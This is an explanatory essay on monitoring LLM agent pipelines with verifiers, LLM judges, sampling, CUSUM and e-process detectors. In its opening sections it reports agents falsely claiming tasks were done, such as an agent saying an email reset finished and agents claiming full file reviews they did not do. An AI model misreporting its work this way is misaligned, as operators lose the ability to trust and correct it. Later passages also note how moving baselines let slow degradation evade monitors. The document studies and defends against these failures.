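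Real systems produce such reports too. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents with email accounts and access to files. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account. After she approved, it reported that the reset was complete, but it had disabled its own email program without properly verifying that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents reported deleting confidential information that remained accessible. The study aimed to show that such failures can happen rather than to measure how often they do.

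*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 32 public incidents, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent claimed success and the facts contradicted it. For each incident, Ng and colleagues identified the least evidence that would have shown the claim to be false. This was a citation lookup in eight cases, a captured log in eight, a test run in seven, human approval in five, a check of an external system in three, and a screenshot in one. They call evidence hard if a program can verify it without trusting the model, and soft otherwise. For example, the message "your refund is on its way" is soft evidence, while an entry in the payment ledger is hard evidence. Of the 12 agent systems they examined, 11 record tool outputs, but only two document a rule that work must pass a hard-evidence check before the system accepts it. Because the audit includes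 only false claims, it can't show what share of all claims are false, and several of its cases involve chatbots that invented facts rather than agents that took actions.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their reports with their tool calls. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those runs its report either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always said something about its coverage, but in 59% of its incomplete reviews it claimed to have read everything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The traces were enough to expose these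 claims because they showed which files each agent had read. Traces are less conclusive about outcomes outside the pipeline, such as whether a payment arrived.

### Verifiers, judges and proxies

Besides the agent's word, an operator has three sources of evidence:

| Evidence | Cost | When available | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier, such as a ledger check | Work to write it, then almost nothing per run | Once the outside system has settled | Misses whatever the check leaves out |
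| LLM judge | One or more model calls per run | Seconds after the run | Accepts confident wording, and may not see the outcome |
| Proxy, such as retries, escalations or run length | Almost nothing | During or right after the run | Moves for reasons unrelated to success |

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp had already received a $45 refund that morning. The lookup tool reads a copy of the database made overnight, which doesn't show that refund, so the decision agent issues another. The letter apologizes for the broken lamp and confirms a $45 refund. An LLM judge that sees only the customer's message and the letter passes the run, because the letter is polite and has the right item and amount. A ledger check fails the run because the refunds total $90 and the customer paid only $45.

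The ledger check works because it doesn't depend on the pipeline's own data. If it used the same overnight copy, it would miss the second payment too. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) likewise takes evidence only from channels the agents can't manipulate, including logs and snapshots of the environment from before and after the run.

However, a verifier needs a correct outcome to compare against. Benchmark designers write one down in advance, but nobody does that for a live refund request. A program can add up payments, but the ledger doesn't show whether the lamp arrived broken. The check therefore catches double payments but misses most wrongful refusals, including those caused by the switch from dollars to cents. Timing is also a problem, because a bank may reject a refund days after the payment system accepted it.

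A run that passes may still be a bad one. Research cited by Ng and colleagues found that 7.8% of plausible code patches on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified failed the developers' wider set of tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* discusses work by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes on an earlier version of tau2-bench violated procedure. The shop's equivalent would be a correct refund to a customer whose identity nobody had checked.

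### How often LLM judges are wrong

A judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate in a predictable way. Let $t$ be the share of correct runs that the judge passes and $f$ the share of wrong runs that it passes. The success rate according to the judge is then

$$A = tG + f(1 - G)$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct refunds and half of the wrong ones. When the pipeline is healthy and $G$ is 90%, the judge passes 86% of all refunds. After the cents fault, $G$ is 80% and the judge passes 82%, so a ten-point fall in $G$ appears as a four-point fall. In general, the change in the judge's pass rate $A$ is the change in $G$ multiplied by $t - f$. An operator who knows both $t$ and $f$ can recover $G$ with $G = (A - f)/(t - f)$, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. But if $t$ equals $f$, the formula divides by zero and the judge's verdicts contain no information about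 success.

The worst judges barely distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that looked only at the outcome flagged 34% of runs in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool or made up a tool argument, and 33% of runs with no fault. A 14-billion-parameter model that read the individual steps caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms. An 8-billion-parameter model given the same task flagged every clean run.

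Access to an agent's steps isn't always enough to tell whether it met the goal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested whether five judge models could tell false claims of success from real successes. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an AUROC of 0.64, and 0.63 when given the full task specification. AUROC here is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges relied on confident wording in the closing message. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The task was also harder than spotting an invented argument, because the judges had to work out whether a series of tool calls had left the database in the right state.

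Judges do much better when they can compare an answer with a key. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge given the correct answer agreed with people on 48 of 50 cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave judges written subgoals and reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 to 0.92, though it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found that a model and people agreed 88.0% of the time when labeling the errors in a trace, but with a kappa of only 0.54. Two human annotators agreed with each other about as often, so some of the disagreement comes from the labels.

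A judge can also detect a fault that the score doesn't reflect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate caught two of nine recurring problems that people had found in one batch of conversations, and none of 23 defects in another. Yet the underlying LLM judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or the order confirmation, and the judge had scored 113 of them under "brand voice". Its scoring sheet covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, and the gate didn't use any of those scores. The low catch rate therefore reflects the scoring sheet and the gate more than the model's ability to recognize faults. The criteria for the refund pipeline would need separate questions on whether the customer was entitled to a refund, whether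 the amount was right and whether the payment went through.

A judge's error rates depend on the agent it is judging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent had produced them. On the same tasks, stronger agents' failures were more convincing. Suppose an operator measures $f = 4.7\%$ on an old agent and then switches to one for which $f$ is 17.9%, while $t$ stays at 90%. The corrected estimate would be too high by about 1.5 points if the true success rate were 90%, and by nearly eight points if it were 50%. The operator therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again whenever the agent or the judge's own model changes.

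### Proxies

Retries, escalations to a person and run length are tempting metrics because they are easy to calculate from spans. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to write evaluations for agents. The assistants produced more than 12 metrics per agent and favored measurements such as latency and token counts over task success. Some planned careful criteria but then wrote code that counted keywords.

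A proxy's meaning can change with the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analyzed AppWorld runs in which agents that falsely claimed success on easy tasks made 23 calls on average, while agents that admitted failure made 37. On the hardest tasks the order reversed, with 51 calls for false claims and 34 for admitted failures. A rule that treats short runs as suspicious would therefore work on some tasks and mislead on others. A fall in escalations is also ambiguous, because the decision agent may be handling more cases correctly or may have stopped asking for help. The cents fault could leave the number of retries, escalations and steps unchanged.

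Combining many weak signals works better. The same study trained a small classifier on word patterns in tau2-bench runs, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The classifier took 1.19 milliseconds per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. Moving it between airline and retail tasks lowered its AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.70, but 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class raised a simple version to between 0.79 and 0.83.

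The study reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. These figures don't seem comparable, because they imply that false successes make up about 7% of the classifier's sample but 45% of the judge's. Each proportion is the flag rate times the precision (the share of flagged runs that are false successes), divided by the share of false successes found. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. The classifier still has a higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, but by a smaller margin.

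### Tiered scoring and sampling

In tiered scoring, quick checks run on every trace, and slower ones run only on a random sample or on traces that a quick check has flagged. At four seconds per call, an LLM judge could score all of the shop's 200 daily runs in about 13 minutes. Human reviewers' time is scarcer, because 200 five-minute reviews would take almost 17 hours. At 200,000 requests a day, judging every run would take about 220 hours of model time, so the shop would probably have to limit the judge to some of the runs as well.

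If the operator grades a random share $q$ of $N$ daily runs, there are $qN$ graded runs, and the standard error of the estimated success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{G(1-G)}{qN}}$$

Grading all 200 runs gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points when $G$ is 90%. A 10% sample leaves 20 graded runs a day and a standard error of 6.7 points. On average, the sample contains two wrong resolutions a day when the pipeline is healthy and four after the cents fault, a difference that chance can easily produce on a single day. It takes ten days of sampling to collect as many graded runs as one day of full grading.

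Flagged runs need separate treatment in the average. Suppose the cheap checks flag 20 of the 200 runs, and ten of these turn out to be wrong. Reviewers grade all 20, plus a random 18 of the other 180, and find one wrong resolution among the 18. Pooling the results gives 27 correct out of 38, or 71%, although the pipeline is right 90% of the time. The remedy is to weight each graded run by the inverse of its chance of selection, $q_i$:

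$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{graded}} \frac{R_i}{q_i}$$

The ten correct flagged runs count once each and the 17 correct sampled runs count ten times each, which gives 180 out of 200. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities, because a judge's error rates may not carry over from one agent to another. Its full procedure has not yet been tried with live LLM judges.

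The random sample can also catch faults missed by the checks that flag runs. The cents fault raises no flag, but a 10% sample would include about two of the 20 wrong letters it produces each day, and a reviewer could recognize the error by comparing the price in the trace with the shop's catalog. This requires the operator to keep the traces of unflagged runs, including the opt-in text, until the sample has been drawn and graded.

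## Detecting a decline across many runs

Grading gives each of the pipeline's answers a one or a zero, and the operator has to decide when there are too many zeros. The refund pipeline gets about 20 requests a day wrong when it is healthy, but the number varies, so 25 wrong answers in one day may be due to chance. Factories have dealt with the same problem since the 1920s using statistical process control, a set of methods for detecting changes in a process from a stream of measurements. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor deployed language models the same way, checking whether the system's behavior has changed instead of whether one answer is good.

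### Why a daily test raises false alarms

Suppose the shop grades all 200 requests and tests every evening, at the usual 5% level, whether the success rate has fallen below 90%. On any one evening, a healthy pipeline has a 5% chance of failing the test. Over 30 evenings, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, and over a year the shop should expect about 18 false alarms. The 5% applies to a single test on a sample whose size the operator fixed in advance, so an operator who tests every day and acts on the first bad result has a much higher overall chance of a false alarm.

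A stricter limit helps, such as the one in a Shewhart chart, which signals only when a result is far from the average, often by three standard errors. For 200 daily requests, that limit is about 83.6%, and a pipeline that had dropped to 80% would fall below it on roughly nine days out of ten.

The chart works badly if the shop grades only ten requests a day. Suppose it signals when five or more of the ten are wrong. A healthy pipeline would set it off about once in 612 days, but a pipeline whose accuracy had fallen to 80% would set it off on only 3.3% of days, so the average wait is 30 days. Many of those days would have three or four failures, but the chart doesn't carry them over to the next day. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a tutorial by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), calls this "information loss".

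### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that carries the evidence over from one observation to the next. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, compares two descriptions of the process. In the shop's case, the healthy pipeline fails 10% of requests and the degraded one fails 20%. Each graded run gets a score $\ell$, the logarithm of how much more probable its result is under the second description than under the first:

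$$\ell = \begin{cases} \ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 & \text{if the run failed} \\ \ln(0.8/0.9) = -0.118 & \text{if it succeeded} \end{cases}$$

Let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ scores. While the pipeline is healthy, the average step is $0.1 \times 0.693 - 0.9 \times 0.118 = -0.037$, so the sum tends to fall. After the cents fault the average step is $0.2 \times 0.693 - 0.8 \times 0.118 = 0.044$, and the sum tends to rise. Its lowest point therefore lies close to the moment of the change. Page's statistic is the height of the sum above its lowest point so far, which a program can update with one addition per run:

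$$W_n = S_n - \min_{0 \le k \le n} S_k = \max(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

The monitor signals when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Because $W_n$ can't go below zero, new failures in a pipeline that has worked well for a year don't first have to cancel out all the earlier successes.

Suppose the shop sets the threshold at $b = \ln 1000 = 6.91$. Starting from zero, ten failures in a row would reach it, and it takes about six successes to offset one failure. If the shop grades every request, a typical day after the cents fault has 40 failures and 160 successes, which add a net 8.9 to the statistic. A typical healthy day would subtract 7.3 if the statistic had no lower limit.

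*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies the same calculation to the steps inside one run, but here each observation is a finished request.

### False alarms against delay

The average run length is the average number of graded runs before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the false-alarm rate is its reciprocal. A CUSUM with threshold $\ln A$ has an average run length of at least $A$, so the shop can expect at least 1,000 graded runs between false alarms. The average detection delay is approximately the threshold divided by the average step after the change:

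$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{b}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)} = \frac{6.91}{0.0444} \approx 156 \text{ graded runs}$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the healthy and degraded descriptions, and the average step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The delay is under a day if the shop grades all 200 requests and about 16 days if it grades ten. The fault would produce about 16 wrong letters before detection in the first case and about 310 in the second.

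| Guaranteed average between false alarms | Threshold | Delay in graded runs | Grading 200 a day | Grading 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs | 4.61 | 104 | half a day | 10 days |
| 1,000 runs | 6.91 | 156 | under a day | 16 days |
| 10,000 runs | 9.21 | 207 | one day | 21 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 52 graded runs to the detection delay. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but makes false alarms more frequent. In an example by Xie and colleagues, a small shift occurred at observation 500, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

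No other method can do much better than Page's procedure on the same data. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that its worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, recounts this result. To detect the cents fault sooner, the shop has to accept more false alarms, grade more runs or grade them more accurately.

Detection takes much longer when the judge is less accurate. The imperfect judge described earlier makes the fall from 90% to 80% look like one from 86% to 82%. A CUSUM tuned to that smaller fall has an average step of only 0.0062 after the change, so the delay grows from 156 graded runs to about 1,120, or more than five days of full grading.

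The guarantee of 1,000 runs is only a minimum. An approximation that accounts for the size of the steps puts the true average in this example above 30,000, so an operator who estimates the average by simulation could lower the threshold considerably. An operator can also set the threshold from recorded data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests five detectors on long dialogues, chooses the most sensitive setting that keeps false alarms on stationary streams within a fixed limit. This requires records from a period when nothing was changing.

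*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the waiting time before a false alarm is roughly exponential, so a false alarm can come early even when the average wait is long. If the average were 1,000 graded runs, the chance of a false alarm within the first 200 would be about 18%.

The operator also has to specify in advance how large a decline the CUSUM should look for. The shop's version has a positive average step only if the success rate falls below about 85.5%. If the rate falls from 90% to 88%, the average step is still negative, and the monitor signals only after an unlucky cluster of failures, which takes several thousand graded runs on average. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on how agents can reuse memory safely, notes that analyses of mistuned CUSUMs usually assume a positive average step after the change. It also identifies a flaw in an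 earlier proof that the delay is infinite without one.

### Bets against "nothing has changed"

These sums can also be understood in terms of a hypothetical bettor, a view that leads to monitors that need fewer assumptions. The bettor starts with $1 and bets on failures in the refund pipeline. If the true failure rate is 10%, fair odds are nine to one. The bettor stakes one ninth of the current wealth on each run. If the run fails, the wealth doubles, and if it succeeds, the wealth shrinks to eight ninths. The average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$, so the bettor gains nothing on average. If the failure rate has risen to 20%, the average multiplier is 1.11 and the wealth tends to grow. The CUSUM's two steps are the logarithms of 2 and $\tfrac{8}{9}$.

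An e-process is the wealth from such a series of bets, and its size measures the evidence that something has changed. The bettor may choose each stake on the basis of past results, but has to choose it before seeing the next one. If $E_n$ is the wealth after $n$ runs and nothing has changed, Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, states that

$$P\big(E_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\big) \le \alpha$$

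With $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $10 is at most 10%. Suppose that each bettor stops on reaching $10. The bets are fair, so the average final wealth can't exceed the original $1, but it would if more than one bettor in ten left with $10. Because the bound applies to all the runs together, the operator can check the wealth after each one without raising the chance of a false alarm above 10%, whereas repeating the 5% test daily does increase the chance of a false alarm.

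A single bettor who starts long before the fault is a poor detector, because 1,000 healthy runs will usually have used up almost all of the dollar. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by having a new bettor start with $1 at every run. Following the richest bettor gives a CUSUM. Adding up everyone's wealth gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, with total

$$M_n = (1 + M_{n-1})\, e_n, \qquad M_0 = 0$$

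where $e_n$ is the multiplier from run $n$. On average, the total can't exceed the money that the bettors have brought in, which is $1 per run. It therefore takes at least 1,000 runs on average to reach $1,000 if nothing has changed.

The operator doesn't need a full statistical model or independent runs, as long as each bet is fair given everything that happened before. Shin and colleagues, for example, monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed average of 1,000 games between false alarms, their monitor detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the shop could combine bets tuned to success rates of 88%, 85% and 80% without having to guess the size of the decline.

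### Did the pipeline change, or the judge?

A change in the judge can also lower the score. If a provider replaces the model behind its API, or a colleague edits the scoring prompt, the measured success rate may drop even though customers get the same resolutions. To distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the agent, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses anchors, a fixed set of old items with human labels. The current judge regularly rescores one randomly chosen anchor. Because the items and labels never change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

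For an anchor with human score $h$ and judge score $y$, both between 0 and 1, let $g = (y - h + 1)/2$, and let $g_0$ be the average of $g$ over all anchors when monitoring begins. A bettor who expects a harsher judge multiplies the wealth by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. A second bettor, with the sign reversed, looks for a more lenient judge. Li runs one such pair for each scoring criterion. With five criteria there are ten bettors, and keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 10% means waiting until one of them has multiplied the starting money by 100.

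A separate monitor tracks the live scores. If only this monitor signals, the verdict is that the system has changed. If the anchors signal, the verdict is that the judge has changed, unless the live monitor signaled earlier by more than a permitted gap, called the guard window. The guard window is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores, and the live monitor may react first.

Li tested the method on two public datasets, one of assistant responses and one of summaries, using streams of 1,200 items in which the change came at item 300. One judge change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, and another gave the original judge a stricter prompt. The comparison included a rolling z-test, which repeats a 5% test on the most recent observations each time a new one arrives and which Li calls the industry default. It also included the Page–Hinkley test,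 a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for responses and the second for summaries:

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the lenient model | Detected the strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| Anchor e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

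The rolling z-test was the fastest, but 16 of its 60 alarms on responses and 10 of 60 on summaries came before the change. The e-process took a median of 498 responses to detect the lenient model, which would be about two and a half days of the shop's requests, and 370 to detect the strict prompt, which would be just under two days.

Identifying the cause of a change took more anchors than detecting the change. With 200 anchors and one rescoring per five live items, the method misclassified the strict prompt as a system failure in 29 of 120 runs on responses when the guard window was 50 items, and in 10 of 120 when it was 300. On summaries, the longer window reduced the errors from five to none. When Li used only 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, the method misclassified an artificial harsh shift in the judge as a system failure in 48 of 60 runs on responses and 58 of 60 on summaries.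 The live monitor had reached its threshold before the anchors reached theirs. The lenient model could not cause this error, because the live monitor detects only falling scores.

Judging with the method's main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live item. This configuration identified 41 of 60 planted declines in responses and 56 of 60 in summaries. A cheaper version cost 21% but missed most declines. If the system and the judge change together, the verdict is "judge", so a real decline can stay hidden until someone recalibrates the judge. Anchors also go out of date, so someone has to relabel them after a rule change such as the longer refund window.

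Anchors would also miss the problem found in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, where an unchanged judge accepted more failures from one agent than from another. The anchors contain an old agent's work, so they can't show how the judge treats a new agent's mistakes. The shop would have to add examples from the new agent.

### Changes that nobody anticipated

The monitors above follow a score that someone has chosen. The success rate is the right score for the refund pipeline, but a shop that can grade only ten of its 200 daily requests still has the text of the other 190. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the bettor choose what to look for as texts arrive. Before each new text, the bettor uses the earlier ones to propose a feature that seems to have become more common. The return on the bet is the feature's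 value in the new text minus its average in a calibration set of texts from before monitoring began. In simulations, 30 calibration texts were generally enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended rate.

In one version, a language model extracts key phrases from the texts, a clustering program groups them into topics, and the model turns the topics that have changed most into yes-or-no questions. After the cents fault, this monitor might produce the question "Does the letter ask the customer to send the item back?"

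Zhou and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version with language-model questions detected the shift faster than any other practical method, and only slightly slower than a monitor built with knowledge of the true shift. A monitor with a fixed description of the right topic was surprisingly slow, apparently because the description matched the data poorly. In bird photographs, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, the fastest method combined the questions with embeddings (numerical representations of the content), and the questions alone came second.

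The third test used drafts of clinical notes from an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and the clinicians' edits to them. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a model update in February 2026. Embeddings and the combined method detected the change fastest, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions gave a more useful explanation, showing that clinicians were removing unnecessary material less often. The monitor had correctly detected a change, but many of the rheumatologists involved said that the update had improved the notes.

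An alarm from this kind of monitor is therefore a reason to grade a sample of recent runs, because only the grades can show a decline. The theory assumes that the texts are independent and that the model answering the questions stays the same, so an unannounced update to that model could cause a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on the simpler versions and argue that the results carry over to the version with language-model questions, which cost a median of $2.26 per stream of reviews and $13.59 per stream of clinical notes.

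### Baselines that move

Harmless changes are common enough that an operator may want to update the baseline automatically. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that asked each other questions, some with answers that changed over time. A control chart with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms as the agents continued to learn. When the limits were calculated from the latest 200 observations, most of these alarms disappeared.

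However, the moving limits also adjust to real declines. Once a lasting shift fills the window, it becomes the baseline, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm level. Helm and colleagues prove this for independent observations, although they acknowledge that even their simulated data weren't independent. A CUSUM that estimates its baseline from recent data has the same weakness, and someone who degrades a system slowly enough could avoid detection. If the shop compared each day with the previous 30, a drop to 80% that went unnoticed for a month would look normal from then on. A moving baseline suits descriptive measures such as letter length, but a fixed standard of 90% is safer for the success rate. The shop should change that standard only deliberately, for instance after testing an edit.

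### Dependent runs, small groups and rare failures

Related requests weaken the guarantee on false alarms. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops, so the runs of a deployed system are rarely independent. Suppose every customer sends the same refund request twice and both copies get the same result. Each step of the CUSUM then counts double, so a threshold of 6.91 works like one of 3.45, and the guaranteed average number of requests before a false alarm falls from 1,000 to about 32 distinct requests. E-processes don't solve this automatically. They allow dependence, but only if the chance that the next run fails stays at or below 10% whatever happened before, which may not hold when one failure makes another more likely. Counting each cluster of related requests as a single run removes the most obvious part of the problem.

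An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose ten of the 200 daily requests concern subscriptions, and the pipeline's success rate on them falls from 90% to 50%. The overall rate falls only to 88%, and the shop's CUSUM would need several thousand graded runs to detect that. A separate CUSUM for subscriptions, set to detect a fall to 50%, would need about 14 subscription requests, or a day and a half. Li found the same pattern in an experiment where quality fell in one topic. A pooled monitor never detected the mild version of the decline, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same sampling rates. More monitors create more chances for a false alarm, so Li raises each monitor's threshold to compensate.

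Some failures are too rare for any of these methods to detect an increase quickly. If the pipeline pays a fraudster once in 10,000 requests and the rate doubles, a CUSUM with the shop's threshold would need about 179,000 graded requests to detect the change, or almost two and a half years of full grading. Monitors can also signal too late in short deployments. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed 48 recorded streams of four tasks each from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Without a monitor, the agents committed an average of two violations per stream. One of the monitors stopped 31 of the streams but prevented only 0.44 violations per stream, because most had already happened by the time it signaled. The study concludes that operators also need to restrict what agents can access and check their actions while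 they run.

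## Detecting a failing run before it ends

A monitor that relies on grades can react only after the customer has received the wrong letter. To stop the letter from being sent, it has to assess the run while the agents are still working, with only a partial trace and no outcome to grade.

### Why an unfinished run is hard to judge

To detect a failing run early, a monitor should estimate the probability that the finished run will fail, given the steps so far, rather than the quality of the work so far. Suppose an LLM judge reads the trace of a broken-lamp request just after the lookup agent has finished. If the judge scores progress towards the goal, it will give a low mark because the customer has no refund or reply yet, but every successful run looks the same at that point. An error message is also ambiguous, because the agent may retry and recover.

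The early steps of a run often contain little evidence about whether it will fail. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. Across five benchmarks, only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. The judges saw the complete run, so the evidence would probably be harder for a live monitor to detect.

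A monitor cannot tell a failing run from a successful one before the two diverge. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at the same phone-support task that began with the same diagnosis and the same purchase of extra data. One agent then checked the phone's network mode and got picture messages working. The other repeated earlier repairs, never changed the mode, and gave up at step 20. The monitor had signaled at step 13.

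This makes it hard to train a monitor on past runs. The simplest method labels every partial run with its final outcome, so the harmless opening of a failed run counts as an example of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) looks for the first critical error that the agent never corrected and treats the steps before it as valid. Huang and colleagues train their monitor to predict whether the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, such as three. Baidya and colleagues train a model to learn from final outcomes which turns matter. Compared with the simplest method, their approach raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer-support conversations, but only from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld.

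A monitor that waits for more evidence will be more accurate but less useful. Baidya and colleagues express the trade-off as

$$J_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\, R_{\text{acc}} - (1-\alpha)\, C_{\text{delay}}\big]$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct prediction, $C_{\text{delay}}$ is the cost of waiting, and the operator chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the refund pipeline the cost of waiting jumps when the decision agent issues the refund, so an alarm that comes one step before the end of the run may already be too late.

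False alarms are also a problem, even at a low rate, because most runs are healthy. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, Huang and colleagues caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. At that rate, the shop's 180 good runs a day would produce 18 false alarms, while the 20 bad runs would produce between 11 and 19 correct ones. Even if the monitor caught 93% of failures, about half of its alarms would be false. Huang and colleagues also haven't measured how it performs on tasks and agents not in its training data.

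### Predicting the next healthy step

These monitors need examples of failed runs, which a new pipeline may not have. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* learns only from healthy runs. It describes each step with 43 numbers, which cover the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and the action, including the tool, the response time and any error. A small network then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Its internal connections are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the final layer and takes 1.7 seconds.

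The monitor measures how surprising each step is by comparing the prediction $\hat{x}$ with what happened, $x$:

$$q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_d \left(\frac{\hat{x}^{(k)}_{t,d} - x_{t,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ runs over the numbers that describe the step, $\sigma_d$ is the usual size of the error on healthy runs, and the average is over $K$ networks. If the usual error in predicting response time is 0.5 seconds and one prediction is off by 2 seconds, its term is $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$. A CUSUM adds up the surprises, so many small ones can also trigger an alarm. Text, uncertainty and actions each have their own CUSUM, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three crosses a threshold that only 5% of healthy validation runs reach.

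In simulations, the monitor detected 70.7% of failures, an average of 4.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4.4% of healthy runs. However, the simulator generated the data directly and gave each kind of failure its own signature, so these results show only that the monitor can recover patterns built into the data.

In tests on real agents, mostly with deliberately introduced faults, the detection rate depended heavily on the type of fault. The monitor caught 48% to 100% of runs in which the agent repeated itself in a loop, but at most 20% of those in which it had retrieved the wrong document. The monitor also needs enough steps to detect a failure. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of traces from another project, it detected 50.9% of the failures that left it at least nine steps, but only 4.8% of all failures at the 5% budget, about what random alarms would achieve. Most of the failed runs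 ended within three steps of the first fault. A refund request takes only a few steps, so the shop should expect a detection rate closer to 4.8%.

The monitor prepares and scores a step in less than a millisecond, whereas an LLM judge needs a model call. Collecting new healthy runs to recalibrate it whenever the agent changes takes more effort. When a monitor calibrated on one model was moved to another on the same tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.527). Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. The study also found that a wrong but well-formed value, such as an amount in cents instead of dollars, is undetectable without an outside reference, however well the monitor is calibrated.

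### Testing a verifier's scores

An operator may already have an LLM judge or another verifier that scores every step. An operator who stops any run whose score falls below, say, 0.3 doesn't know from that limit alone how many good runs they will stop. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) converts the scores into a test with a false-alarm rate that the operator chooses.

Let $S_1, \dots, S_t$ be the scores so far. The test asks how much more common this sequence is among runs that end in failure than among runs that end in success:

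$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}$$

If nearly all refund runs get a low mark after the lookup, that mark is about as common in good runs as in bad ones, and $M_t$ stays near 1. The test therefore doesn't treat unfinished work as bad work. In a run that will succeed, $M_t$ behaves like the bettor's wealth in the previous section, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%.

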